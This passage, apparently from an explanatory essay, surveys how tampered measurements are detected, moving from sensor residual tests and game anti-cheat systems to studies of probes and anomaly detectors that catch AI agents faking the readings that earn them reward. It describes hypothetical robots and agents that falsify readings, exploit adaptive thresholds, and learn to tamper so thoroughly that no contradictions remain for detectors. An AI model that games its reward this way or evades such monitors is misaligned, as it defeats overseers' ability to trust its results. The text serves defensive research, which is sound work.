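The miss rate is useless against such an opponent, since it is 100% by definition. Urbina and colleagues instead ask how large an error an undetected attacker can cause, given an acceptable time between false alarms. With a single-reading test, the attacker can be off by the full threshold every time. The running sum is stricter. Each step adds at least $z_t - k$ to it, so if it never exceeds $h$, the residuals over $N$ readings satisfy

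$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} z_t \le h + Nk.$$

If the robot in the warehouse example could make the scale show any weight, the single-reading test would let it add 30 grams to each of 1,000 boxes, or 30 kilograms in total. The running sum would limit the total to 5.05 kilograms, about 5 grams a box.

The robot could still wait until the sum is at zero and then inflate one reading by up to 55 grams without setting off an alarm, which is more than the single-reading test allows. The warehouse should therefore run both tests, although this will cause more false alarms.

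The reward gained from the remaining error depends on the reward program. If the program gives reward for each gram, an extra 5 grams per box adds a small but permanent bonus. If it rewards only boxes within 50 grams of the listed weight, 5 extra grams help only with boxes that fall just short of that range, so a robot that leaves out a 400-gram jar gains nothing from them.

In one experiment by Urbina and colleagues, false readings made a tank look emptier than it was. An error of 0.3 metres was enough to make it overflow. The single-reading test prevented the overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms, while the running sum prevented it with one false alarm in about 170 minutes.

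Better predictions also narrow the range of false readings that escape detection. In the same researchers' tests with falsified acidity readings, an attacker could make the water acidic enough to cause damage in less than three minutes without two of their models detecting it. With the most detailed model it took more than five minutes, but none of the models could prevent the damage indefinitely.

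The physical rule about junctions had a similar effect in Melbourne. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew everything about the detector and controlled one counter. The attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's estimated pedestrian traffic undetected without the rule, and 4.3% with it. An attacker who controlled 20 counters could misplace about 51% even with the rule. These are minimum estimates, because a better search might have found a more damaging attack.

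### When training changes what is normal

The conformal guarantee assumes that new honest readings resemble past ones, but training changes how the robot behaves. A robot that learns to set boxes down faster will shake the scale more. Its honest readings will then have larger residuals than those used to set the threshold, and the false alarm rate can rise well above the target. Those false alarms would discourage the robot from working faster. The guarantee also limits only the false alarm rate, not the share of falsified readings that pass.

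An adaptive threshold would fix the first problem but create a worse one. The update rule treats every alarm as a false alarm, so it would raise the threshold in response to tampering, as it did in response to the pandemic. Suppose the robot starts to falsify 5% of its readings and the detector at first flags them all. The threshold rises until the detector flags only 1% of all readings. At least four in five falsified readings then pass and earn reward, which leads the robot to falsify more.

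The threshold should instead adapt only to readings that someone has verified as honest, for example by reweighing the box with the robot's arm out of reach. Attempts made under the same policy are roughly exchangeable, so the guarantee would hold for the rest of that batch, but it would lapse as soon as training updated the policy. Setting a threshold for a 1% target requires at least 99 verified readings, and the warehouse would have to collect a new set after every update that noticeably changed the robot's behaviour.

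## Checking whether the behaviour is possible, and whose it is

Training can change how a robot packs a box, but it can't make the arm move faster than its motors allow, so checks based on such limits don't need recalibrating after every policy update. Online games rely on such checks because each player owns the computer that reports what the player did.

### What a game server can rule out

Suppose a game lets characters run at up to 5 metres per second, and each player's computer reports the character's position every tenth of a second. The server can reject any two reports whose distance $d$ and time gap $\Delta t$ break the rule

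$$d \le v_{\max}\,\Delta t + \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ is needed because internet connections are uneven. If several reports are delayed and arrive together, an honest player's character seems to jump. But with an allowance of 0.1 metres, a cheat can cover 0.6 metres every tenth of a second instead of 0.5, and run 20% too fast. The server can prevent this by also checking the total distance over a full minute, when the same allowance is tiny compared with the permitted 300 metres.

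Many games go further and accept only the player's key presses. The server then calculates the character's position, so the player can't send a false one, but software can still generate the key presses.

Reaction time is harder to judge. In athletics, a sprinter who reacts to the gun in less than a tenth of a second has made a false start. A game server could apply the same limit to the time between an opponent's appearance and the player's shot, but players often guess where an opponent will appear and fire early. If an honest player does this in 2% of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of ten or more early shots in 50 encounters is about one in 20 million.

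Even that error rate isn't quite negligible in a popular game. Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive had about 600,000 ten-player matches a day in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. At that volume, the rule would accuse an honest player about every three days.

### Jumps across the map

In location-based games such as Pokémon Go, players collect things at real places, and their phones report where they are. Software that supplies false coordinates lets someone in Paris play as if they were in Tokyo. Signed satellite signals don't prevent this, because the player controls the phone and can replace the position after the receiver has calculated it.

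The server can calculate the speed that two reports imply. Paris and Tokyo are about 9,700 km apart, so reports from both within ten minutes imply a speed of 58,000 km/h. Over short intervals the calculation is less reliable. Qi and colleagues note that satellite positions sometimes jump, so that a vehicle seems to cover a large distance in a moment. If each position can be wrong by up to $e$, the calculated speed can be wrong by up to

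$$\frac{2e}{\Delta t}.$$

For an error of 50 metres, that is 360 km/h over one second but only 6 km/h over a minute.

A cheat can wait as long as the flight would take and then move the false position along the street at walking pace. The speed limit slows this kind of cheating, but an invented walk passes the check just as a real one would.

### Recognising automated aim

Most cheating in shooting games breaks no hard limit on what a player can do. An aimbot, which aims for the player, can move the crosshair at a speed a person could manage. A wallhack shows the player where opponents are behind walls, but the player still does the moving and aiming. Detecting either requires statistics on how people play.

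*Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents HAWK, a cheat detector that imitates an expert reviewer. It works from match recordings, so it needs no software on the player's computer. One part follows the player's actions over time. Another uses 28 statistics, such as the average reaction time and how much it varies. A third compares the player's understanding of the game with their results in combat, since expert shooting from a player who moves like a beginner is suspicious. HAWK combines the three results in a weighted sum and flags the player if the sum passes a threshold.

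The researchers tested it on real Counter-Strike matches. The aimbot test had 884 known cheaters and 8,163 players whom the gaming platform considered honest. The table gives results for four thresholds, which the researchers chose using separate data.

| Aim in choosing the threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Flagged players who were known cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct verdicts | 3.4% | 65.5% | 53% |
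| Balance of misses and false alarms | 15.1% | 38.0% | 31% |
| Catch at least 70% of cheaters (main test) | 28.5% | 27.4% | 22% |
| Catch at least 90% of cheaters | 63.8% | 11.0% | 13% |

None of these settings would be good enough for automatic bans. In the main test, HAWK flagged 2,326 supposedly honest players and 642 cheaters.

Some of the supposedly honest players were cheating. The platform banned 97 of the 2,326 within 65 days. Experts also reviewed 60 false alarms from the validation data, half of them from the wallhack set, and the platform confirmed that 12 were cheaters. Even if a fifth of the false alarms in the main test were also cheaters, the false alarm rate would still be about 24%.

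In another 15 of the 60, a stronger player seemed to have used a weaker player's account to raise its rank, so the skill was real but not the account owner's. The platform banned none of these accounts because it could not prove who had been playing.

*XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a later detector that uses only the two angles of a player's view. It calculates how fast the aim moves, how it accelerates and how sharply it turns in the roughly 1.5 seconds around each kill. Tested on 5,486 Counter-Strike 2 players, 350 of them cheaters, it classified about 88% correctly. In the main test it got 89% right, compared with 64% for a simple threshold on shooting accuracy and 74% for one on acceleration.

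These percentages make the detectors look better than they are, because a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 94% of the players. The paper's "false positive rate" of about 6% is also misleading. It is the share of wrong verdicts among verdicts of each kind, averaged with weights based on the number of players, rather than the share of honest players who were flagged.

The detector's true error rates can be calculated from the other figures. The main test had 1,881 players, 127 of them cheaters, and the detector made about 209 mistakes. To match the published averages, it must have flagged about 178 honest players and missed about 31 cheaters. Its false alarm rate was therefore 10% and its miss rate 24%, which is better than HAWK's main result, though the game and players were different.

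Very good players can cause false alarms in cheat detection. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection* (2026) describes an earlier detector that first separates cheaters and excellent players from everyone else, then distinguishes the cheaters from the excellent players. The detector's false positive rate was 0.7%.

### Copying an honest player

A cheater who knows about such detectors can make an aimbot smoother and slower. Zhang and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose, because a cheater who plays exactly like an ordinary player gains nothing. They tested 22 cheaters who were within 10% of the average for honest players on one of the measured features, and their detector still caught 18 of them.

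That is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test. None of the 22 matched the honest average on two features at once, and nothing suggests that any of them was trying to evade this detector. Training an AI agent against the detector would push all the features towards acceptable values together.

The argument also depends on how cheating helps a player in a shooting game. An aimbot helps only if the player hits more opponents, and those hits appear in the recording. However, a warehouse robot that makes an open box look closed can produce a reading that looks like honest success and still get the full reward.

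### Volunteers as a jury

Valve long had other players judge suspected cheaters. In its original Overwatch system, according to the Counter-Strike Wiki, volunteers watched eight rounds of a suspect's match. If they collectively found the suspect guilty of cheating "beyond a reasonable doubt", the ban was permanent.

A neural network called VACnet later began supplying cases too. Valve programmer John McDonald explained it at a developers' conference in 2018, PC Gamer reported. For each shot, VACnet receives the changes in the aiming angles from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. It uses 140 shots to estimate how likely a jury would be to convict. Players' reports led to a conviction 15–30% of the time, compared with 80–95% for VACnet's cases.

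When Valve quietly extended VACnet to another game mode, the conviction rate was 99% until cheaters adapted. McDonald (2018) says in the summary of his talk that certain types of cheats became a hundred times rarer, and that regular retraining lets the network detect new cheats within hours.

A conviction rate doesn't measure how often a detector flags honest players or misses cheats. If VACnet sent only the most blatant cases to the volunteers, nearly all would end in conviction even if it missed most of the cheating. The network also learned from earlier verdicts, so if volunteers tend to mistake brilliant players for cheats, VACnet will learn the same mistake, and the resulting convictions will be counted as successes.

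Small-scale evidence suggests that experienced reviewers are fairly accurate. In the *XGuardian* study, four former Overwatch reviewers each judged six recordings and got 23 of the 24 verdicts right. In the other case, the reviewer found an honest, experienced player guilty. Reviews took an average of three and a half minutes without the detector's explanations and just under two minutes with them, although the recordings differed between the two conditions.

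If a detector with a 10% false alarm rate checked every player in 600,000 Counter-Strike matches a day, reviewing the honest players it flagged would take nearly 20,000 hours a day, even at two minutes per player. A game company therefore has to set a much stricter threshold or check only some of the players.

Valve has since reduced the volunteers' role. Понікарчик (2026), in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*, reports that a limited number of players can review suspicious matches again, but their verdicts are used to train VACnet and don't directly affect the suspect. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reports that Counter-Strike 2 now attributes some bans to VACnet.

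Mistaken bans remain a problem. In December 2025 Valve reversed some bans it had issued by mistake. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that a month later many more players said they were innocent, including a designer of a map that Valve had just added to the game. Cheaters also claim to be innocent, so we can't work out an error rate from the complaints alone.

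### Targets that only a machine sees

Newer aimbots are harder to catch by their movements. They recognise opponents in the picture on the screen, as a person does, and imitate the way a hand moves a mouse. They can also run on a second computer, where software on the first can't reach them.

In *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added patterns to a game's scenery that image-recognition software mistakes for a player but that people ignore. An aimbot keeps locking on to these patterns, so the match recording shows it repeatedly aiming where there is no player. The decoys worked 96.9% of the time against one publicly available aimbot. The researchers report a false positive rate of about 2 in 100,000 in simulation.

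This test doesn't depend on how well anyone aims, so it won't flag an excellent human player for aiming well. An AI agent that plays honestly might still fail, because the agent would probably also use a neural network to recognise opponents, and the decoys could fool that network as they fool the aimbot's.

### Two power meters on one bicycle

In virtual cycling, a rider pedals a real bicycle on a stationary trainer, and a character on the screen moves according to the measured power and the rider's stated weight. On a steep climb, where air resistance matters little, the speed is roughly

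$$v = \frac{P}{m\,g\,s},$$

where $P$ is the power, $m$ the mass of rider and bicycle, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $s$ the slope. With 300 watts, 75 kg and a slope of 8%, the character climbs at about 18 km/h. A power meter that reads 10% too high adds nearly 2 km/h, and so does a stated mass that is 10% too low.

Organisers of elite races on platforms such as Zwift have therefore asked riders to record their power on a second device, often a meter in the pedals or cranks. If each meter is accurate to within 2%, two honest recordings can differ by about 4%, so comparing them can't expose a smaller exaggeration. Nor can it reveal a false weight, because both meters measure only power, so organisers have also asked for videos of riders being weighed.

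Human limits provide a further check. The best professional climbers can sustain a little over 6 watts per kilogram for half an hour, so a reading of 8 from an unknown amateur is suspicious. This check would miss an amateur who can produce 3 but reports 3.3. Only the rider's own past results could make that reading look odd, and improved fitness could also explain the increase.

In 2019 British Cycling stripped Cameron Jeffers of its first national title in virtual racing, banned him for six months and fined him £250. He had used software to simulate rides that unlocked a faster virtual bicycle, which he then used in the championship. Two power meters on race day would have agreed, because the false readings came from earlier rides. Any reading that can affect a later reward therefore needs checking too.

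### Who was driving?

Phone-based car insurance has the same problem as the borrowed game account. Insurance Times describes how customers could record a bus journey as their own driving or leave the phone in a more cautious relative's car. Fitting a box to the car avoids some of these problems. When engineers from the telematics broker Carrot fitted one, they asked customers for a cup of tea to check whether they lived at the address.

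App developers said they could detect when someone other than the user was driving. Penny Searles of the telematics firm Wunelli claimed in the same article that its algorithms could "benchmark an individual from the first couple of hundred miles", but she gave no error rate.

Published studies are less reassuring. *Driver Identification by Neural Network on Extracted Statistical Features from Smartphone Data* (2020) lists results from earlier research. One system told 11 drivers apart with 80% accuracy, and groups of two or three with 90%. When a car had one main driver, the system recognised impostors with 80% accuracy. Another study, with a year of data from 217 families, reached about 88% accuracy. A third reached 99%, but with only ten drivers.

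All three relied on data from the car's internal network, such as pedal positions or engine readings. A phone app normally has no access to this data, so the results have little bearing on Searles's claim.

An accuracy of 80% is also too low for judging single trips. If somebody else drives on 2% of trips, and the system is wrong 20% of the time about both impostors and policyholders, only about 7.5% of its alarms would be real. An honest customer who makes 40 trips a month would trigger about eight false alarms a month. Combining many trips would help, but only against an impostor who drives often.

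A more basic weakness is that if the cautious relative carries the phone from the first day, the app learns the relative's driving style as the customer's benchmark. The system can then detect a change of driver, but not that the wrong person was driving all along.

Only two of the 30 recent studies that Qi and colleagues reviewed dealt with driver identification. One used 30-second stretches of steering data and tested its method on 95 drivers. The reviewers doubt that the method would scale, because it compares each new trip with every stored driver. An insurer that only needs to know whether the policyholder was driving could compare the trip with that one person's profile, which would take much less computation.

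Telling a driver from a passenger is a separate task. *TEXIVE* (2013) uses the phone's motion sensors to infer which side of the car a person gets in on and whether they sit in the front or the back. In a car with the steering wheel on the left, someone who gets in on the left and sits in front is presumably the driver. But the readings for the same movement vary with how the person carries the phone. *Smartphone-based Vehicle Telematics* (2016) notes that such methods typically assume the phone is in a pocket or handbag, or need a second phone or the car's own data for comparison. A customer who wants to look like a passenger therefore has an incentive to carry the phone somewhere else.

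### Setting limits for a robot

Suppose the warehouse robot has to pack 12 items from a shelf 0.8 metres away. Its arm moves at no more than 2 metres per second, and each grip takes at least half a second. If it carries one item at a time, it needs at least

$$12 \times \left(\frac{2 \times 0.8}{2} + 0.5\right) = 15.6\ \text{seconds}.$$

The reward program could refuse any reward for a box that appears full sooner than the robot could have packed it. Without this limit, if faking the readings takes 2 seconds, the robot could collect nearly eight rewards in the time it takes to pack one box. With the limit, the robot can still fake the readings, but it has to wait, so cheating is no longer faster than working.

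The robot may learn to pick up two items at once. It could then pack the box in about 8 seconds, and the program would penalize a real improvement. The 15.6-second limit depends on the engineer's assumption that the robot moves one item at a time, as well as on the motors. A safer limit would use only what the machine can physically do. If the order weighs 6 kg and the gripper can lift 3 kg, the robot needs at least two trips, or 2.6 seconds. That limit holds for any way of lifting the goods with the gripper, but the 2-second trick would only have to take 0.6 seconds longer to meet it.

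Energy provides another limit. Lifting 6 kg by half a metre takes at least

$$6 \times 9.81 \times 0.5 \approx 29\ \text{joules}.$$

If a meter on the robot's power cable shows less than 29 joules while the box fills up, the robot didn't lift the goods. The meter should be out of the arm's reach. Motors waste a lot of energy, so a robot that just waves its arm will easily use that much. The check is therefore better at showing that a human colleague did the packing than at proving that the robot did.

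Software agents have limits of this kind too. A program that checked the NetHack agent's level as well as the screen would have withheld the reward for the hallucinated Oracle, because the agent was still on the first level. To write this check, the designers would have needed to know the layout of the dungeon but not how well a good player does.

Human norms are much less useful. Without any tampering, a chess engine can find moves that no person could, and a robot may pack more steadily than any worker could. If the reward program cancels rewards for performance above the human range, training will teach the agent to stay within that range. The agent's own past results are a better guide to what is unusual, but a sudden improvement may be what the training was meant to produce, so it is a reason to look more closely at how the agent did it rather than to cancel the reward.

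Recognising an agent by its style won't work well either, because two robots that run the same neural network move the same way, and further training changes how they move. A signed record of which program sent each command to the motors is more useful. In the StarCraft II experiment, such a record would have shown that the game's built-in program was commanding the soldiers when they won.

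## Training detectors on known tampering and on a model's own knowledge

The Counter-Strike detectors were trained on data from players whom the gaming platform had already identified as cheaters. A company without such data can pay people to cheat. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, tried this with a phone app that classified the person carrying it as walking or sitting. They mention a life insurer that gave a 15% discount to customers who were active for at least 15 minutes a day, which gave customers a reason to fake activity by shaking the phone while sitting.

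### Fourteen people and a phone

Each of the 14 volunteers first sat for five minutes and walked for five minutes, carrying the phone however they liked. The researchers turned every four-second stretch of motion data into 260 numbers, such as averages, extremes and the strength of different rhythms. They used these numbers to train a random forest of 200 decision trees that vote on the activity.

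The volunteers then had to make the app report walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. The app classified their activity every second and beeped whenever it was right, so they could tell which movements worked. Anyone who fooled it more than half the time in a trial earned two dollars. The researchers then added the deceptive data to that person's training set, retrained the app and asked them to try again.

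Four people never fooled the app. Most of the others fooled it more than 95% of the time on their first attempt. Seated volunteers shook the phone, moved it in circles, or put it in a pocket and moved their legs. Walkers mostly tried to walk very smoothly. The results section reports one to three successful rounds, although the abstract mentions people who needed five rounds of retraining. The experiment ended after a single failed round, so some people might have found another trick with more time.

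Saeb and colleagues also asked whether deceptive data from some people helps to catch deception by others. They trained new classifiers on one to 13 people and tested them on people left out of the training. Some classifiers learned only from honest data and others from both honest and deceptive data, with the same amount of data in total.

| Training data | Accuracy on deceptive data, one person in training | Accuracy on deceptive data, 13 people in training |
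|---|---|---|
| Honest only | 38% | 47% |
| Honest and deceptive | 59% | 84% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The abstract compares 38% with 84%, but part of that 46-point gain comes from having 12 more people in the training data. With 13 people in both training sets, the deceptive data added 37 points. Accuracy on honest data hardly changed, so the improvement didn't bring many more false alarms.

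The better average doesn't help the insurer, though. When people sat and pretended to walk, the classifier was right 75% of the time after training on 13 people and 76% after training on one. The improvement from 59% to 84% came from people who walked and pretended to sit, which matters more to a hospital that wants to know whether a patient has got out of bed. If a quarter of the seconds still count as walking, someone who sits and pretends to walk for an hour is credited with about 15 minutes of activity, which is just enough for the discount.

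### When nobody can label the tampering

Saeb and colleagues knew which data were deceptive because they had told people when to sit. A warehouse could similarly ask its engineers to fake some packed boxes. But a robot may find tricks that no engineer thought of, and the company won't know which of the robot's thousands of rewarded boxes to label as fakes.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, created four datasets for this situation. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each case consists of a text that describes what happened, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome, which the detector never receives in training. The cases come in two sets:

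- In the trusted set, the cases are simple and the measurements always match the truth.
- In the untrusted set, the cases are more complicated and some involve tampering, but nobody has marked which.

In the warehouse, the trusted set might contain boxes packed by a slow, hand-written program that the engineers fully understand. The untrusted set would contain the boxes packed by the trained robot.

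When all the measurements are positive, a case is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The detector gives each case a score, and the benchmark measures how often a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Robometer got 85% on this same measure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

### A diamond in a vault

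The best-studied dataset is based on a thought experiment from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center. Each case is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then each perform a few operations on the vault. Finally, three measurements check whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

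| What happens | Diamond still there | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| The protector adds shiny glass and the robber takes the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The protector adds a very hard rock and the robber takes the diamond | No | No | Yes | No |
| As above, but the protector has also falsified the shine and description | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

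The last row is a fake positive. Its measurements are the same as those in the first and third rows, so no rule based only on the measurements can distinguish it from them. The fourth row, where the tampering only partly worked, makes detection possible.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for the actions. The trusted set uses only the easy templates, which never produce a fake positive. The training data had 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted cases, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% had only negative measurements, and 15% had both positive and negative measurements.

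The test set leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. An equivalent case in the warehouse would be a robot packing the box properly while its gripper rests on the scale. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a detector would withhold the reward for such a box.

### Turning a predictor into a detector

The techniques start with a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements from the program's text. For the vault, they used a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

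A model that predicts all three measurements well has probably worked out somewhere along the way whether the diamond is still there. Its output doesn't reveal this, because the correct prediction for a fake positive is also three times yes. But the answer may be present in its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read it from them:

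$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The hard part is training the probe without any examples labelled as fake.

A model trained on the trusted set could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the measurements are positive", because both are correct for every trusted case. Roger and colleagues use this training as one of two simple baselines. The other uses the predictor's own confidence, which may be lower for fake positives.

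**Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to distinguish cases whose measurements disagree from trusted cases, where there was no tampering. In the vault, a disagreement nearly always means that somebody tampered and only partly succeeded. The probe may also recognise tampering that succeeded completely, if the activations for partial and complete tampering have something in common.

**Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. Many of the untrusted positives are real, so the labels are poor. The technique works only if fake positives look less like the trusted cases than the real untrusted ones do.

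**Probing after concept erasure** first removes from the activations the information about whether all the measurements are positive. Let $n$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, that leads from the average activations of the other untrusted cases to those of the untrusted positives. The technique replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot n)\,n$$

and then trains a probe on the trusted set. With the measurements' verdict gone, the probe has to find some other way to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and the presence of the diamond is a natural candidate.

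**Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the whole model further. The model still learns each individual measurement from all the cases, but it no longer learns the overall verdict from the untrusted positives, because they would teach it to answer yes whenever the tampering is thorough enough.

For a ceiling, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe with the true outcomes, which nobody would have in practice.

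| Technique | Score on the vault | Result on a second dataset, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.93 | Best of the techniques, well below the ceiling |
| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Better than the baselines |
| Probing after concept erasure | Above 0.89 on average | Better than the baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | Poor |

The paper is inconsistent about how close these techniques come to the ceiling on the vault. According to its results section, they do not come close, but a summary table lists four that do. The ceiling cannot be higher than 1, so the best technique is at most 0.07 below it.

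The explanation for why exclusion fine-tuning works also looks doubtful. A simpler version, without the extra training on individual measurements, scored 0.90, so the training that was supposed to make the technique work seems to have contributed nothing.

### What a score of 0.93 means for the reward

Using a detector in practice requires a threshold. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the unlabelled positives, assuming that the lower curve contains the fakes, and aimed to miss 5% of them. The evidence-of-tampering probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe missed 3.5%. This is encouraging because they chose the threshold without labels.

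They don't give the false alarm rate at that threshold. If the two curves were equally wide, a score of 0.93 and a miss rate of 3.8% would imply a false alarm rate of about 38%. Of the 1,000 untrusted positives in the vault, 200 are fake and 800 are real. The detector would pass about 8 of the fakes and 500 of the real ones, reducing the share of fakes among rewarded cases from 20% to under 2%. It would also withhold the reward from about 300 real successes. That might be acceptable for a robot that can easily practise more in simulation, but an insurer couldn't reject valid claims at that rate.

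### Where the techniques stop working

The stories dataset is closer to how people might supervise a capable AI system. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and describes its plan. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive an auditor instead, for example with a fake copy of the bank's website. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find on the website, in a call to the bank, and in the transaction records.

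The ceiling was close to 1, so the model's activations contained nearly all the necessary information, but no technique extracted all of it. Roger and colleagues' probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5. It had learned a feature that correlated with good outcomes in the simple stories and with fake ones in the complicated stories.

They then made a version in which each text states whether the auditor will find signs of tampering. This should make the task easier, but the evidence-of-tampering probe failed. It had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something, not whether there was tampering, so it missed deceptions that left nothing to notice. An AI system that plans its tampering carefully would have to consider whether it will get caught, so the same failure could well occur outside this artificial version. Training the entire model afresh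 to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of adding a probe to the predictor, worked much better and scored between 0.90 and 0.95 in some variants.

The task in the third dataset is to determine whether a text meets a certain condition, based on later changes to the text. The evidence-of-tampering probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling. In the fourth, the model has to judge whether a piece of code is correct, and the measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests. This is the most realistic of the four datasets, and no technique did better on it than the simplest baselines. One reason is that the task was hard for the models. A more basic reason is that a program that passes some tests and fails others usually contains an ordinary bug, so the probe learns to recognise bugs instead of tampering.

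Even the good result on the vault may depend less on the model's knowledge than it seems. Roger and colleagues replaced the programming keywords and common words with random letters, and the scores barely changed. They take this as a hint that the model relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than on its understanding of code.

### Looking for two explanations that disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the vault and the stories with a new method, ACE. The trusted set fits two explanations, and ACE tries to learn both by training two classifiers that must each be right on the trusted cases but disagree on some of the untrusted ones.

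Let $p_1$ be the first classifier's probability that the outcome is good, and $p_2$ the second's. Among the untrusted cases, ACE picks those for which $(1-p_1)\,p_2$ is largest, meaning that the first classifier leans towards no and the second towards yes. It then adds the penalty

$$-\log(1-p_1) - \log p_2,$$

which pushes the two further apart on exactly those cases. If all goes well, the second classifier ends up predicting whether the measurements are positive and the first whether the diamond is there.

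ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence-of-tampering probe on the vault. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the probe. It used no measurements from the untrusted set, so it doesn't depend on tampering that partly failed. That could be valuable with a skilled agent that never leaves contradictory readings.

However, ACE has to be given a lower limit for how often the two explanations disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. In their experiments with other datasets, ACE did badly when the limit was above the true rate. A warehouse that doesn't know how often its robot cheats could easily set the limit too high, which would push the method towards finding fakes among honest boxes.

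The old probe also did better in their experiments, scoring 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original work. They suspect chance differences in training the predictor are responsible and warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a score of 0.985 would mean a false alarm rate of about 10% instead of 38%. It's a little worrying that a detector's quality could depend this much on the random numbers at the start of training.

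### Flagging unusual activity inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's activations on trusted cases and flags any later case where the activations look different, whatever the reason. It requires neither contradictory measurements nor a guess about the number of fakes. It resembles the insurance check trained only on honest driving, except that it monitors the inside of a network instead of a car. One common score is the distance of the activations from the trusted average, computed with the same formula that Murguia and Ruths use to combine the residuals of several sensors.

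Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on two language models whose behaviour they had trained to depend on a name given with each question. Each model answered as well as it could if the name came from one group, such as Alice, and used a faulty rule if it came from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could spot the Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names.

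An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, points out that a detector could get a perfect score on that version just by noticing which name was in the question. With 16 names in each group, scores fell on many of the tasks, sometimes by a lot.

The table gives average scores across the tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
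| Distance from the trusted average | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Comparison with the most similar trusted cases | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best detector that could also use unlabelled test cases | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Detector scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Several detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 with Mistral but 0.49 with Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the approach may be good enough only where little is at stake.

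Running several of these detectors together wouldn't help much. Most of those based on activations did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Detectors based on how changes to the activations affect the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two types brought no improvement.

The experiment shows how hard it is to recognise from a network's internals that it is working differently, even when just a name triggers the change. None of these models tampered with anything, and tampering might leave a stronger or weaker trace.

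### Tricks that the detector hasn't met

A detector trained on examples of tampering is most useful if it also catches methods not in those examples. The two approaches have different requirements and provide different evidence about whether a detector can do this.

| | Saeb and colleagues | Roger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of tampering | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Several measurements of one outcome | Not necessary | Necessary for the best technique |
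| Access to a model's activations | Not necessary | Necessary for the probes |
| What was new in the test | The people | Some of the actions |
| Did anyone try to evade the detector? | Yes, but not the one that scored 84% | No |

The phone experiment tested new people, but they probably didn't use new tricks, because most people who have to fake a walk from a chair will shake the phone. Saeb and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a phone in a clothes dryer, on a pet or in a friend's pocket. The app would correctly classify a friend's walk as walking anyway, because it only has to recognise the activity, not who is carrying the phone.

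Roger and colleagues withheld a quarter of the hard templates from training and tested the detectors on programs that used only the withheld ones. The detectors scored about the same as they did on familiar templates. This is better evidence about unseen methods, but the same people had written all the templates in the same style. With smaller models trained on little code, the results depended heavily on which templates were withheld.

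Neither study tested its detector against anything nearly as persistent as an AI agent in training. A beep guided Saeb's volunteers much as reward guides an agent, but each volunteer's experiment ended at the first failed round, whereas an agent in training can fail thousands of times and keep trying. The vault programs came from templates, so they couldn't adapt to the detector. Roger and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest tests with agents that have an incentive to avoid detection.

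Such an agent could also leave the best probe with little training data. If contradictory readings reduce its reward, it will learn to tamper thoroughly or not at all, leaving few examples of partial tampering for the probe to learn from. Roger and colleagues propose two remedies. People could produce partial tampering by hand, a return to something like Saeb's use of paid volunteers. Or engineers could train a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for contradictions, in an environment where its tampering does no harm.

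### How many tasks can be measured this way?

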